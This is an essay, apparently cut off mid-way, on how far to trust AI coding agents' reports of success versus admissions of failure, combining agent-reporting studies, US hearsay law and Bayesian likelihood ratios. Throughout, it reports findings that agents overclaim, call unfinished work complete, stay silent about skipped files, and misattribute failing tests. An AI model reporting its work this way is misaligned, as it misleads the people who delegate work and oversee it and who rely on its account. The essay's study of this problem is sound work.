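# Why reports against the author's own interest are more credible, and what AI agents' admissions of failure are worth

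## The question and the terms it needs

People tend to believe a statement more readily when it damages the person who makes it. A waiter who steers a customer away from the most expensive dish earns more trust than one who recommends it, and evidence law has an exception to the ban on hearsay based on a similar idea. People might apply the same habit to AI agents, which are programs that carry out work on someone's behalf. An agent usually finishes by describing how the work went, and some of those descriptions are unflattering. Do an agent's unflattering reports about itself deserve the extra trust that a person's do?

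Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to migrate a database, which means moving a company's records from one database system to another without losing or garbling any. A set of 40 automated tests checks the result. She returns from a meeting to find one message from the agent, which might read "all 40 tests pass" or "three tests fail and I could not fix them". Which message should she believe more readily, and why?

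Most people would pick the message about the failing tests, because nobody seems to gain by inventing it, whereas a careless or dishonest worker would report 40 passes just as a good one would. They may well be right, but their reasoning comes from long experience with human workers, who have wages and reputations and usually know whether the job is done. It needs to be examined before anyone applies it to a program.

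### Agents and their final reports

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. Most agents are built around a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text. The model itself only writes. The software around it passes some of that writing to a computer as commands and returns the results to the model as text. This repeats until the model writes a message with no command in it, which is the final report. Coding agents, which read, edit and run software, are the most familiar kind. Software engineering made up nearly half of the actions that Anthropic saw agents take through its public programming interface.

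In its final report, an agent tells the person who delegated the task what it did, changed and checked. Developers increasingly hand over a task and read the report without having followed the steps, and a later agent that picks up the same work may rely on it too. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that the report therefore often becomes the main account of what happened. They compared 435 reports sampled from real sessions with the records of the work and found that 37.24% contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support.

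One reason the developer doesn't simply look at the work is that there is so much of it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that in about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, each user instruction led to an average of around 10 actions, and sometimes more than 100, along with some 2,400 words of output. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. A developer in that position knows what she asked for but has only a hazy idea of how the agent did it.

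She could insist on approving every action, which is Claude Code's default. Many people stop doing so. Anthropic found that newer users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share passed 40% among users with 750 sessions behind them. (The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they had not stopped paying attention.)

Records of the work exist, and the developer in the example could rerun the 40 tests with one command. But checking everything an agent reports uses up the time that delegation was meant to save, and a person without the right expertise may not know what to check. Sorting out a doubtful report also takes work. In the disputes that Yang and colleagues traced, it took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user. So the developer has to decide how far to trust the message before she decides how much of the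 work to inspect.

### Admissions, false successes and false admissions

An *admission of failure* is an agent's report, true or false, that it did not do the task, made an error or caused harm. A *false success* is a report that the task was done when it was not, and a *false admission* is a report of failure or fault when there was none.

| | Agent reports success | Agent reports failure |
|---|---|---|
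| Agent did the task | True report of success | False admission |
| Agent did not do the task | False success | True admission of failure |

How well the work went and how truthfully the agent described it are separate matters. An agent can fail and describe the failure exactly.

Some real reports do not fit the four boxes because they leave the failure out. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to review collections of files and used the logs to check which files each agent had opened. It sorted the reports of agents that had skipped files into three classes: those that admitted the gap, those that did not mention it, and those that claimed a complete review. It counted silence as misleading, along with the explicit false claim. That seems right, since a person who asked for a full review will take silence about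 gaps to mean that there are none.

Other reports mix true statements with a false conclusion. One case collected by Yang and colleagues resembles the invented one. A user asked an agent to change a database so that every table, whether new, rebuilt or recovered, would have the same indexes, which are structures that speed up searches. Two tests of the indexes passed, and the agent announced "All tasks complete." But the task was unfinished. The agent's code stopped early whenever a table's key already had the new form, so it never added any indexes that table lacked.

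This matters for the message "all 40 tests pass" because the developer cares about the migration, and the message only describes the tests. An agent's own tests can be a weak guide to whether its work is correct. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build software features in stages, 73.8% of stages ended with the agent's own tests passing. Only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests that decided the score, barely more than the 50.4% of all stages that did. When the agent's own tests ended in failure, the work still passed the hidden tests 45.2% of the time. An agent that truthfully reports three failing tests might therefore have produced a working migration and three faulty tests.

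The other half of the gloomy message, "I could not fix them", is harder to check. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, gave agents two to four hours for each step of long programming tasks. In 26% of the failed steps, the agent named specific failing checks or missing features but stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left. "Could not" in such a report may mean only that the agent stopped trying, in which case the report is right that the work failed but gives the wrong reason.

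### Reinforcement learning and outcome reward

How an agent reports depends largely on its training. A language model first learns to predict text, and developers then train it further, often with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, usually several times, and a grader gives each attempt a numerical score, called the reward. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numerical settings to make what it wrote in higher-scoring attempts more probable and what it wrote in lower-scoring ones less probable. Over many tasks, the model develops habits without anyone having to write them down as rules. A habit can form around anything that accompanies a high score, including things the developers never thought about.

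The grader may be another model that has learned what people prefer, or a program such as a unit test (a small automatic check of one piece of code). *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practical handbook on this kind of training, describes the first as teaching taste and the second as teaching judgment. Programs are popular as graders because they are cheap to run and their results are hard to dispute. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how an influential reasoning model was trained mainly with rewards for correct answers and for using the required format. For code, correctness was checked by running the answer against test cases.

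An *outcome reward* scores only whether the task succeeded. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes it as a function of the task x and the model's answer y:

R(x, y) = 1 if the verifier finds y correct, and 0 otherwise.

A process reward, by contrast, scores the intermediate steps. Suppose the developer's migration were a training exercise with an outcome reward that required all 40 tests to pass. An agent that got 37 of them to pass would score 0 whether or not it admitted that the other three had failed, because the reward doesn't measure candour. How this affects a model's reporting depends on the details of the training. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies when rewards of this type teach a model to make claims it cannot support.

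### Sincerity and accuracy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* asks an old philosophical question: what reason does a hearer have to believe a speaker who could be lying or mistaken, with only the speaker's word to go on? An argument that protects against one of these failings may do nothing about the other.

The philosopher Bernard Williams named the matching virtues sincerity and accuracy. A review of his last book, *Truth and Truthfulness*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains sincerity as expressing what one actually believes, and accuracy as investigating carefully before believing it. The reviewer adds an awkward case in which someone shouts that a bear is coming, but it is an enemy in a bear suit. The warning is false, even though it is sincere and the speaker may have looked as carefully as anyone could.

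A person reading a report needs to know whether the speaker is right, however carefully the speaker formed the belief. Researchers who test AI models use "accuracy" in this plainer sense. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty by comparing what a model states with what it believes, and accuracy by comparing what it believes with the truth. It leaves open whether a model "really" believes anything, and counts as a belief whatever the model holds to consistently when asked in different ways. This is workable for simple facts such as the capital of France, but harder for the state of a half-finished migration. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a statement of research aims, acknowledges that honesty has no operational definition where researchers cannot tell what a model takes to be true.

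A person who stands to gain from being believed has a motive to lie. When someone who stands to lose speaks up despite the motive to keep quiet, the hearer can more or less rule out a self-serving lie. This is evidence that the speaker is sincere, but not that they have the facts right. The prospect of loss might make someone check more carefully before confessing, but a sincere person can still be mistaken about their own failure, just as they can about their own success.

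Agents can easily make honest errors, if "honest" is the right word for them. Zeng and colleagues found that agents typically stopped work once the public tests, or tests they had written themselves, passed. When an agent misreads the instructions, its own tests repeat the misreading, so the faulty code passes. In one run, an agent built a program for laying out web pages that passed every public test but got the size of floating elements wrong. Only 2 of the public tests covered the layout of these elements, compared with 22 of the hidden tests. An agent that reports success after passing the public tests has not concealed anything. The reverse also happens, in that an agent may report reading a file it never opened, yet what it wrote about the file may happen to be correct.

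### The everyday argument and three doubts about it

The everyday argument is that people seldom say things that harm their own interests unless they believe them, so a report of one's own failure deserves more belief than a report of one's own success.

The argument works well for many people in many situations, but it does not establish how much more belief the report deserves, which has to be calculated. Each step of the argument also relies on something that may be missing when the speaker is an AI agent.

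An AI agent may have nothing to lose by admitting failure. A contractor who admits to botching a migration may lose the fee and the next job. The agent earns no fee, and the reward that shaped it in training was a number in a calculation, which it does not receive when it later works for a customer. The company that built the agent does have its reputation and revenue at stake, but it is far from obvious whether the company's stake, or the pressure of past training, can substitute for a personal interest.

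An agent also may not know that it failed. If it hasn't noticed a fault, it has nothing to admit, so ignorance mostly produces false reports of success. It may not recognize a failure even with clear evidence. In 321 of the 367 stages on *FeatureArc* that ended with the agent's own tests failing, the agent attributed the failure to something unrelated or already present. Some of those explanations may have been correct. But a developer learns little from the absence of an admission, since the agent may have seen the failing tests and decided they were not its fault.

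The last doubt is whether agents admit faults for reasons unrelated to the truth. People sometimes confess to things they did not do, under pressure or to please the questioner, and a model whose training rewarded agreeable answers might give way to any user who objects. Yang and colleagues faced this problem because all their cases began with a user challenging an agent's claim and the agent conceding that it was wrong or unsupported. They checked the records of the work rather than treating the concession as proof. For 56 of the 395 claims, the records did not show what state the work had been in, leaving little evidence beyond the user's complaint and the agent's concession.

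## Statements against interest and party admissions in evidence law

In the law of evidence, the everyday argument appears as an exception to the ban on hearsay, and judges and scholars have disputed the argument's limits for more than two centuries. The House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025) defines hearsay as a statement that a person makes outside the current trial or hearing and that a party offers to prove the truth of what it asserts. Suppose a witness testifies, "My neighbour told me he broke the window." That testimony is hearsay if a lawyer offers it to prove that the neighbour broke the window.

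Nobody can question the neighbour, who may have been lying or mistaken, or the witness may have misunderstood him. A witness in court swears an oath, speaks in front of the jury and faces cross-examination. But the advisory committee that drafted the federal rules, whose notes appear in the United States Code's *Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013), thought it would be folly to exclude all evidence that doesn't meet these conditions. It kept the traditional general ban on hearsay, with exceptions for statements made in circumstances that seem to make them trustworthy.

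### What Rule 804(b)(3) requires

Under Rule 804(b)(3), the exception for statements against interest, a judge asks whether a reasonable person in the speaker's position would have made the statement only if they believed it to be true, given the damage it could do them. The test therefore concerns the speaker's sincerity, not their accuracy. The committee's reason for the exception went slightly further, assuming that people do not make statements that damage themselves "unless satisfied for good reason that they are true". Someone about to acknowledge a large debt will presumably check the books first, but may not.

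A statement qualifies only if it would harm the speaker's financial or property interests, undermine a legal claim the speaker has against someone else, or expose the speaker to civil or criminal liability. The committee had wanted to add statements that would expose the speaker to hatred, ridicule or disgrace, because it considered the motive to avoid these as strong as a financial one. The House of Representatives removed this addition because it thought such statements were not reliable enough, and the Senate agreed. A merely embarrassing statement therefore does not qualify. The damage must also be serious, since people often say mildly unhelpful things about themselves.

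The judge decides whether a statement was against the speaker's interest based on the circumstances when it was made. Park's *The Rationale of Personal Admissions* (1988) quotes an example from the evidence scholar Charles McCormick. A man remarks that a promissory note, a written promise to pay, is a forgery. He later acquires the note and sues to collect on it. His remark now ruins his case, but he had nothing to lose when he made it, so the harm is not evidence that he was sincere.

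The speaker must also be unavailable as a witness, for instance because they have died, cannot remember, refuse to testify or have a legal privilege not to. The drafters considered a statement against interest better than no evidence, but not as good as testimony in court. A Senate committee saw a good case for dropping the unavailability requirement, and the New Jersey Courts, which describe these statements as "inherently trustworthy and reliable", do not impose it.

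In criminal cases, if the statement tends to expose the speaker to criminal liability, corroborating circumstances must also clearly indicate that it is trustworthy. Before 2010, the text of the rule imposed this condition only on statements that would help to clear the accused, but it now covers those that prosecutors offer too. An amendment that took effect on 1 December 2024 requires judges to consider all the circumstances in which the person made the statement and any evidence that supports or undermines it. *Rule 804. Exceptions to the Rule Against Hearsay* explains that most courts already looked at such evidence, but some refused to consider anything beyond the statement and its setting. When a third party has confessed to a crime, a judge must now consider whether anything places that person near the scene, as well as the timing and spontaneity of the confession and the person's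 likely motives.

### Confessions by people who are not in court

The corroboration condition is a compromise in an old dispute. Suppose a defendant accused of murder can show that someone else confessed to the killing and then died. For a long time, most courts would not hear that confession, even though by the everyday argument it should be excellent evidence.

An English decision about a dukedom set the pattern. In *The Sussex Peerage Case* (1844), Augustus D'Este claimed the titles of his late father, a son of George III, and had to prove that his parents had married in Rome in 1793. The clergyman who was supposed to have performed the ceremony was dead, but he had told his own son about it. The Royal Marriages Act required the king's consent to such a marriage, and the king had not given it, so the clergyman might have feared prosecution for his part in it. The House of Lords nevertheless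 refused to treat his account as a statement against interest. The interest had to be financial, and a possible prosecution did not count. (D'Este would have lost anyway, since the judges advised that the Act made the marriage void wherever it took place.)

Limiting the exception to financial interests meant, strangely, that a court could admit a statement because it gave up a small fee, but not because it exposed the speaker to prison. In *Higham v. Ridgway* (1808), an English court had accepted a dead man-midwife's record book as evidence of a child's birth date. The book showed that the family had paid his bill, so the entry went against his interest by giving up his claim to the fee.

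The US Supreme Court kept the limit in *Donnelly v. United States* (1913). Donnelly, who had been convicted of murder, wanted to prove that another man, by then dead, had confessed to the killing. The majority excluded the confession, even though independent evidence supported it. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes dissented, arguing that no statement could be more against a person's interest than a confession to murder, and that courts already accepted a dying victim's accusation as evidence that could hang someone.

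The drafters of the federal rules agreed that the majority's position was "indefensible in logic", according to the notes in the United States Code, but they also understood the courts' worry about fabricated confessions. The witness might invent the whole conversation, knowing that a dead man could not deny it. Or the conversation might be real but the confession false, because the confessor wanted to protect a friend or relative, feared the real culprit or wanted attention. Psychologists have since studied in detail why people confess to things they did not do.

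The Supreme Court cautiously changed course in *Chambers v. Mississippi* (1973). Leon Chambers was on trial for killing a policeman. Another man, Gable McDonald, had confessed to three friends on separate occasions and had signed a written confession, which he later withdrew. Mississippi's rules prevented the friends from telling the jury what he had said. The Court decided that, on the facts of the case, this had denied Chambers a fair trial. McDonald had spoken spontaneously to his friends soon after the shooting, other evidence supported what he said, and he was in court to answer questions.

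Congress enacted the federal rules two years later and extended the exception to criminal liability. The House had considered requiring simple corroboration for confessions by others that would clear the accused, but decided this would achieve little because defendants could corroborate the confessions with their own testimony. It chose the stricter wording about trustworthiness instead, and expected this to change the result in cases like *Donnelly*.

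### Speakers who do not see the damage

The exception depends on the assumption that no one would knowingly and falsely implicate themselves in a crime, as Tague (1981) puts it in *Perils of the Rulemaking Process*. He lists at least six questions a court would have to answer to test that assumption in a particular case. The first is what makes a statement damaging: the plain meaning of the words, their effect in litigation or the speaker's motive to tell the truth. These usually lead to the same result, but they did not in the Tenth Circuit's *United States v. Lozado* (2015).

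Denver police found ten bullets in Gregory Lozado's car, which he could not legally possess because he had a felony conviction. Nearly eight months later, his brother-in-law, Novelle Farris, told investigators that the bullets were his, after they had assured him that they would not arrest him. Farris also admitted to using illegal drugs, and a seldom-used federal law forbids drug users to possess ammunition. So he had apparently confessed to a crime, but probably without knowing it. The trial judge would not let the jury hear Farris's statement about the bullets, and the jury convicted Lozado, who was sentenced to almost 20 years.

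The appeals court upheld the decision for two separate reasons. First, it found that the trial judge could reasonably conclude that Farris's statement was not against his interest, because a reasonable person in his position would not have known about the law. Lozado argued that the legal danger was enough, whether or not anyone knew of it. The court disagreed, because a risk the speaker does not see gives no assurance that he is sincere. It added that a judge should consider any proof of what the speaker actually knew, but the evidence of Farris's knowledge was unclear.

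The court's other reason was that the story had too little support. Farris spoke of 40 to 50 bullets in the car and got the colour of the casings wrong. As a relative, he had a motive to help. Lozado himself had told the police that the ammunition was his.

The first reason rests on rather thin evidence. The trial judge inferred what a reasonable person would know from his own experience that such charges are rare and from Lozado's lawyer not having heard of the law. The Tenth Circuit conceded that this "may not be a strong foundation" for broad conclusions, but Lozado had the burden of proof and offered nothing better. Courts also disagree about the principle, since some have required proof that the speaker was aware of the danger, while the Ninth Circuit has held that only a reasonable person's view matters. The Tenth Circuit's approach makes more sense if the aim is to find sincere statements,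 because a danger can discourage lying only if the speaker knows about it.

The court did not dwell on the fact that two men had each claimed the same bullets, and that each claim looked damaging to the man who made it. Unless they owned the bullets together, at least one of the claims was false.

### Mixed statements

Most confessions also include explanations, excuses and remarks about other people, and a court has to decide whether the damaging part makes the rest more credible. The leading decision on this question is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Williamson v. United States* (1994).

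A deputy sheriff stopped Reginald Harris for weaving on the highway and found 19 kilograms of cocaine in the trunk of his rental car. Harris told a federal drug agent that he had got the cocaine from a Cuban in Fort Lauderdale, that it belonged to Fredel Williamson and that he was supposed to leave it in a dumpster that night. When the agent started to arrange a delivery under police control, Harris admitted that this story was false. He said he had been driving the cocaine to Atlanta for Williamson, who had been travelling ahead in another car and had probably seen the police search. Harris would not let the agent record him and later refused to testify, even with immunity and a court order. The trial judge let the agent repeat what Harris had said, and the jury convicted Williamson.

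All nine justices voted to set aside the appeals court's decision to uphold the conviction. Writing for six of them, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor held that the exception covers only the individual remarks that damage the speaker, not the rest of the story. People may be reluctant to invent crimes of their own, but that doesn't make what they say about others in the same conversation more reliable. She wrote that "one of the most effective ways to lie is to mix falsehood with truth", and that truth which incriminates the speaker is especially persuasive. On this view, a true admission can be dangerous because it makes the lies told with it more believable. In Harris's first story, for example, the cocaine was real, but by his own later account he had made up the Cuban and the dumpster.

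The judge must consider each remark in context. Even a harmless-sounding remark such as "Sam and I went to Joe's house" could be damaging if it ties the speaker to a conspiracy. Harris gave up his only defence when he said he knew about the cocaine, but he lost very little by saying it was Williamson's. He may even have hoped to gain, because minor participants who help to catch the major ones often get shorter sentences. O'Connor sent the case back so that the lower court could examine his remarks one by one.

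Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg and three others agreed with this reading of the rule but would have excluded everything Harris said. The police had caught him with the drugs, so a denial would hardly have helped him. Confessing risked almost nothing and let him present himself as a minor participant. This seems a sound objection to crediting even the damaging parts, because admitting what the listener already knows does the speaker little further harm, however bad the admission sounds.

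Justice Anthony Kennedy, joined by two others, thought the majority had gone too far. He described three positions in the scholarly debate:

| Scholar | Which parts of a mixed statement should come in |
|---|---|
| John Henry Wigmore | Every fact in the statement |
| Charles McCormick | The damaging parts and neutral context, but not self-serving parts |
| Bernard Jefferson | Only the facts that damage the speaker |

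Kennedy favoured something close to McCormick's position. He would have excluded the entire statement if the speaker had a significant motive to win favourable treatment, such as an explicit offer of leniency. He complained that under the majority's rule, if someone confesses "I robbed the store alone", a defendant accused of that robbery could use only the words "I robbed the store". That would be perverse, because "alone" is the word that clears the defendant. But O'Connor's attention to context means a judge could well find that "alone" is against the speaker's interest too, because a robber who says he acted alone takes all the blame and gives up the chance to put some of it on a partner.

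### Party admissions

A different rule allows one side in a lawsuit to use the other side's own words against it. Lawyers long called such words admissions. The official reason courts accept them is different from the reason they accept statements against interest.

Rule 801(d)(2) covers a party's own statements and some that other people make on its behalf, including statements by an employee or agent (here, a person who acts for someone else) about matters within the scope of the job. The statement need not have been damaging when the party made it. Suppose a homeowner seeking a larger loan tells a bank that her house is worth $900,000. If she later argues in a tax case that it is worth $600,000, the government can use what she told the bank, even though it served her interests at the time. Similarly, the remark by McCormick's man who called the promissory note a forgery does not qualify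 as a statement against interest, but the person he is suing can use it against him.

According to the committee's notes in the United States Code, the admissibility of an opposing party's statements is "the result of the adversary system", and "no guarantee of trustworthiness is required". In 2011 the committee removed the word "admissions" from the rule's heading because a statement can fall under the rule without admitting anything, and because people could confuse the term with statements against interest.

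The rule's connection to the adversary system is less obvious, and Park collects several explanations. Edmund Morgan argued that a party can hardly complain that he had no chance to cross-examine himself. Zechariah Chafee thought that a trial is less a search for truth than a way to settle a quarrel without violence, and that people instinctively accept a verdict that rests on the loser's own words. Another scholar, Lev, thought the rule punished parties for inconsistency. Park finds that punishment disproportionate, since an innocent person could go to prison for one false remark made when not under oath.

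Park argues that reliability is a large part of the justification. Most statements that turn out to be useful to the other side were probably against the party's interest when made, and the party can usually take the stand to explain or deny them. Even if the original statement was false, a jury may learn something from the party's change of story. A rule that admits everything will sometimes admit an unreliable statement, but Park thinks this is acceptable because judges can apply the rule instantly. He acknowledges that he knows of no empirical attempt to show that most party admissions were against interest when made.

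His argument explains why the rule does little harm, but it does not make any particular party admission credible. One reason is that a party can make an admission without firsthand knowledge of the facts. In a case that Park cites, the keeper of a supposedly tame wolf accepted that it had bitten a child. His statement was damaging to him and may have been sincere, but he had no personal knowledge of the event. The exception for statements against interest is stricter. It has always required firsthand knowledge, according to a legal encyclopedia that the Tenth Circuit quotes in *Lozado*.

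### Applying the reasoning to an agent's report

Neither rule applies directly to an AI agent. The House Judiciary Committee's text defines a statement as a person's assertion and a declarant as the person who made it, so a program's report is not a statement in this sense. (If a company passes the report on to a customer as its own account of the work, that may be a different matter, because a party can adopt someone else's words.)

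The rules also determine only what a jury may hear. A judge can admit a confession without being certain it is true, because the jury decides whether to believe it. The developer who asked for the database migration has already read the agent's message and has to decide how much of it to believe. She can use the reasons behind the rules to do that, if they make sense for a program.

Suppose the message reads: "Three tests fail because of a fault in the old database. The other 37 pass, and the migration lost no records." Only "Three tests fail" is an admission. The rest of that sentence puts the blame elsewhere, as agents on *FeatureArc* usually did, and the second sentence is good news. O'Connor's reasoning suggests that the developer should trust the explanation and the good news no more than she would without the admission, although its candour may tempt her to trust them more. She doesn't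 have to ignore them, as a court might, but she needs other grounds for believing them.

Ginsburg's point applies to the admission itself. The developer would have discovered the three failures as soon as she ran the tests, so the agent could not have hidden them for long. The admission would be more impressive if the agent had reported something she would probably never have found, such as having overwritten an old backup. Even then, the reasoning in *Lozado* requires a speaker who is aware of having something to lose, and it is unclear whether an agent is.

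Corroboration is easier to apply to AI agents because it does not depend on the speaker's motives. The developer can rerun the tests and inspect the old database for the alleged fault. The federal rules also contain a provision that suits machines better than the hearsay exceptions do. A party can authenticate evidence, which means showing that it is what the party claims, by describing a process or system and showing that it produces accurate results. A speed camera's readings, for example, can be authenticated this way without any inquiry into motive. A developer could similarly judge an agent's admissions by checking how often its earlier ones turned out to be true.

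## Why an adverse report can carry more weight, with the arithmetic

A developer who had checked many of an agent's earlier admissions could count how many were true. The everyday argument is for a hearer who has no such record and must judge the report by what kind of report it is. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The report damages an interest of the speaker.
2. The speaker sees that it does.
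3. The speaker gains nothing larger by making it.
4. The speaker is in a position to know the facts.
5. So the speaker would seldom make the report unless it were true.

The first three premises concern the speaker's sincerity, and the fourth concerns accuracy.

A report that does its author no harm lacks this extra credibility, though it need not be suspect. A surveyor who earns the same fee whatever he finds has no reason to hide damp in a house. But he also has no reason to hold back when he is unsure, so a cautious surveyor may report damp in a dry house. A report also gains no extra credibility when the speaker does not see that it will harm him, as in *Lozado*.

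An adverse report can be less credible if its author secretly gains from it. *Should Managers Provide Forecasts of Earnings?* (Miller, 2009) describes a study which found that companies published gloomy profit forecasts before granting stock options to their managers, and often held back cheerful ones until afterwards. An option is a right to buy shares later at a set price, usually the market price on the day of the grant, so managers benefit if the share price is low that day. A gloomy forecast that lowers the price before the grant therefore benefits the managers, even though it looks like a statement against their interest.

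Even a sincere admission that hurts the person making it can be worthless as evidence if that person doesn't know the facts. Imagine a clerk who cannot tell good work from bad and apologizes for one job in 20, picked more or less at random. He means his apologies and loses some respect by making them, but he is as likely to apologize for a good job as for a bad one.

Even if all four premises hold, they establish only that false admissions will be rare, which is half of what the hearer needs. The damage that discourages people from inventing failures also discourages them from admitting real ones. If it discouraged both equally, admissions would become rarer but no more credible. People's admissions are usually credible because a real failure gives them reasons to speak up that a success does not. They may feel guilty, need help fixing the problem, or expect the truth to come out anyway.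 The four premises don't establish how strong those reasons are.

### Two rates and two ratios

Suppose an agent reports every task as either a success or a failure. Its *admission rate*, a, is the share of real failures that it reports as failures. Its *false-admission rate*, f, is the share of real successes that it reports as failures. The agent therefore reports a share 1 − a of its failures as successes, and a share 1 − f of its successes correctly.

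A *likelihood ratio* measures how far a report should move a hearer's belief. It is the number of times more probable the report is if what it says is true than if it is false. For the two kinds of report, the ratios are:

Admission of failure: a / f

Claim of success: (1 − f) / (1 − a)

If an agent admits 40% of its failures and wrongly reports failure after 2% of its successes, its reports of failure have a likelihood ratio of 0.40 / 0.02, or 20. Its claims of success have a ratio of 0.98 / 0.60, or about 1.6, so they are only weak evidence of success.

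The probability that a report is true also depends on how common failure is. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, multiplies the odds before the report by the likelihood ratio. If 30% of database migrations fail, the odds of failure are 3 to 7 before the agent reports anything. An admission with a likelihood ratio of 20 raises them to 60 to 7, a probability of 89.6%.

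In whole numbers, 300 of 1,000 migrations fail and 700 succeed. The agent admits 120 of the failures and wrongly reports failure after 14 of the successes, so 120 of its 134 admissions are true. Of its 866 claims of success, 686 are true, or 79.2%. The *predictive value* of a given kind of report is the share of those reports that are true.

The formulas also show when an admission carries more weight than a claim of success. That happens when a / f is greater than (1 − f) / (1 − a). Multiplying out gives a − a² > f − f², which is the same as a − f > (a − f)(a + f). As long as the agent admits real failures more often than it invents them, a − f is positive and cancels. What remains is a + f < 1, or:

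f < 1 − a

An admission of failure carries more weight than a claim of success if the agent misdescribes its failures more often than its successes. Speakers who err mostly in their own favour should therefore be believed more when the news is bad. The formula doesn't include motive, so this holds whether they err out of vanity, fear or failure to notice faults. If a speaker described successes as failures more often than the reverse, the good news would carry more weight.

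The admission rate depends on both how many failures an agent notices and how many of those it admits. An agent that notices every failure but hides 60% of them has an admission rate of 40%, and so does an agent that notices only 40% of its failures but admits all of those. If their false-admission rates also match, a developer should give their admissions the same weight. The reason failures go unadmitted matters when someone tries to improve the agent, because encouraging candour will not reveal failures the agent has not noticed.

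### What penalties and rewards do to credibility

The table below applies the formulas to five invented cases in which 30% of tasks fail. The first row is the agent just described, and the others show what might happen if admitting failure brought a penalty or a reward.

| Setting | a | f | Likelihood ratio of an admission | Likelihood ratio of a success claim | Admissions that are true | Success claims that are true |
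|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.40 | 0.02 | 20 | 1.6 | 89.6% | 79.2% |
| Penalty that suppresses mostly false admissions | 0.10 | 0.002 | 50 | 1.1 | 95.5% | 72.1% |
| Penalty that suppresses only true admissions | 0.10 | 0.02 | 5 | 1.1 | 68.2% | 71.8% |
| Reward for admitting failure, true or not | 0.95 | 0.20 | 4.8 | 16 | 67.1% | 97.4% |
| Reward for accurate reports | 0.95 | 0.02 | 47.5 | 19.6 | 95.3% | 97.9% |

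Both penalties cut the admission rate from 40% to 10%, but they have opposite effects on the credibility of the remaining admissions. In the second row, the penalty cuts true admissions to a quarter of their former number and false ones to a tenth, so a larger share of the remaining admissions is true. In the third row, it cuts only true admissions, so a smaller share is true. A penalty therefore makes admissions more credible only if it cuts false admissions by a larger proportion than true ones. With an admission rate of 10%, an admission carries more weight than in the baseline only if the false-admission rate is below 0.5%.

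Whether a penalty for admitting failure makes admissions more credible depends on where the false ones come from. If people invent failures to get attention or to shield a friend, a penalty may well deter them. It does less to prevent honest mistakes, because someone who wrongly believes that a job failed faces the same penalty as someone whose job really did fail. A penalty might make both check their work more carefully, which would prevent some mistakes. But the everyday argument works only if people do check more carefully or if false admissions are mostly lies, and neither is safe to assume about a program.

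Claims of success become less credible under both penalties. The agent now reports 270 of every 300 failures as successes, up from 180. Its success claims are then true 72% of the time, but 70% of tasks succeed anyway, so the developer learns almost nothing from them. Suppressing false admissions hardly helps, because there were so few. Even if the penalty eliminated all of them, success claims would still lose credibility once the agent admitted fewer than about 39% of its failures.

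The fourth row shows the opposite problem, an agent that gains by admitting failure whether or not it failed. It admits nearly every real failure and many imaginary ones. Its admissions are therefore less credible than in any other row, but its claims of success are very credible because it rarely makes one after a failure. Here a + f is 1.15, which reverses the usual asymmetry, so a claim of success should change the developer's belief more than an admission of failure does.

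Rewarding accuracy gives the best results overall. The agent rewarded this way, in the last row, admits 285 of every 300 failures, compared with 30 for the agent in the second row. Their admissions are almost equally credible, at 95.3% and 95.5% respectively, so a developer who looked only at how often admissions proved true would see no reason to prefer one agent to the other.

These figures are illustrative. We would have to measure how often real agents admit their failures and whether training affects them the way one of these penalties would.

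### When failure is rare

An admission can be stronger evidence than a claim of success and still be less likely to be true. In the third row of the table, an admission has a likelihood ratio of 5 and a success claim has one of only 1.1, yet 68.2% of the admissions are true compared with 71.8% of the success claims. The gap widens as failure becomes rarer. The next table keeps the baseline agent's likelihood ratios of 20 and 1.6 and changes only how often its tasks fail.

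| Tasks that fail | Admissions that are true | Success claims that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95.2% | 62.0% |
| 30% | 89.6% | 79.2% |
| 10% | 69.0% | 93.6% |
| 2% | 29.0% | 98.8% |

The two columns are equal when about 22% of tasks fail. At lower failure rates, this agent's claims of success are more likely to be true than its admissions of failure, although its admissions deserve 12 times as much weight.

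An adverse report can carry more weight because of what the hearer already believes. If only one migration in 50 fails, the developer should be 98% confident of success before she reads any message. "All 40 tests pass" raises her confidence to 98.8%, if she treats it as a claim that the migration succeeded. An admission of failure raises the probability of failure from 2% to 29%. The migration probably still worked, but she now has a much better reason to check.

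The admission should usually change her mind more than the report of success, but which message is more likely to be true depends on how often such jobs fail. If she trusts every admission from a very reliable agent, she will often try to fix things that work. Checking may still be worthwhile at a 29% chance of failure if an undetected failure would do much more harm than a wasted hour.

### What a self-interested speaker would say

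So far we have assigned numbers to the rates a and f. Economists try to derive them by asking what a self-interested speaker would say to a listener who understands the speaker's interests. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of this work into two approaches. In models of *cheap talk*, the listener cannot verify what the speaker says, and the speaker faces no direct penalty for lying. In models of *verifiable disclosure*, which go back to 1981 papers by Grossman and by Milgrom, the speaker can withhold information but cannot lie.

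Crawford and Sobel developed the standard model of cheap talk in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). A speaker who knows the facts sends a message to a listener, whose decision then affects them both. In equilibrium, when neither could do better by changing only their own behavior, the speaker divides the possible facts into ranges and reveals only which range the truth falls in.

Suppose the quality of a contractor's work is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100. The client wants to estimate it correctly, but the contractor wants the estimate to be exactly 10 points too high, perhaps because a client who overrated him by more would give him work he could not do. If the client believed exact figures, the contractor would add 10 to the true one, so exact figures cannot be credible.

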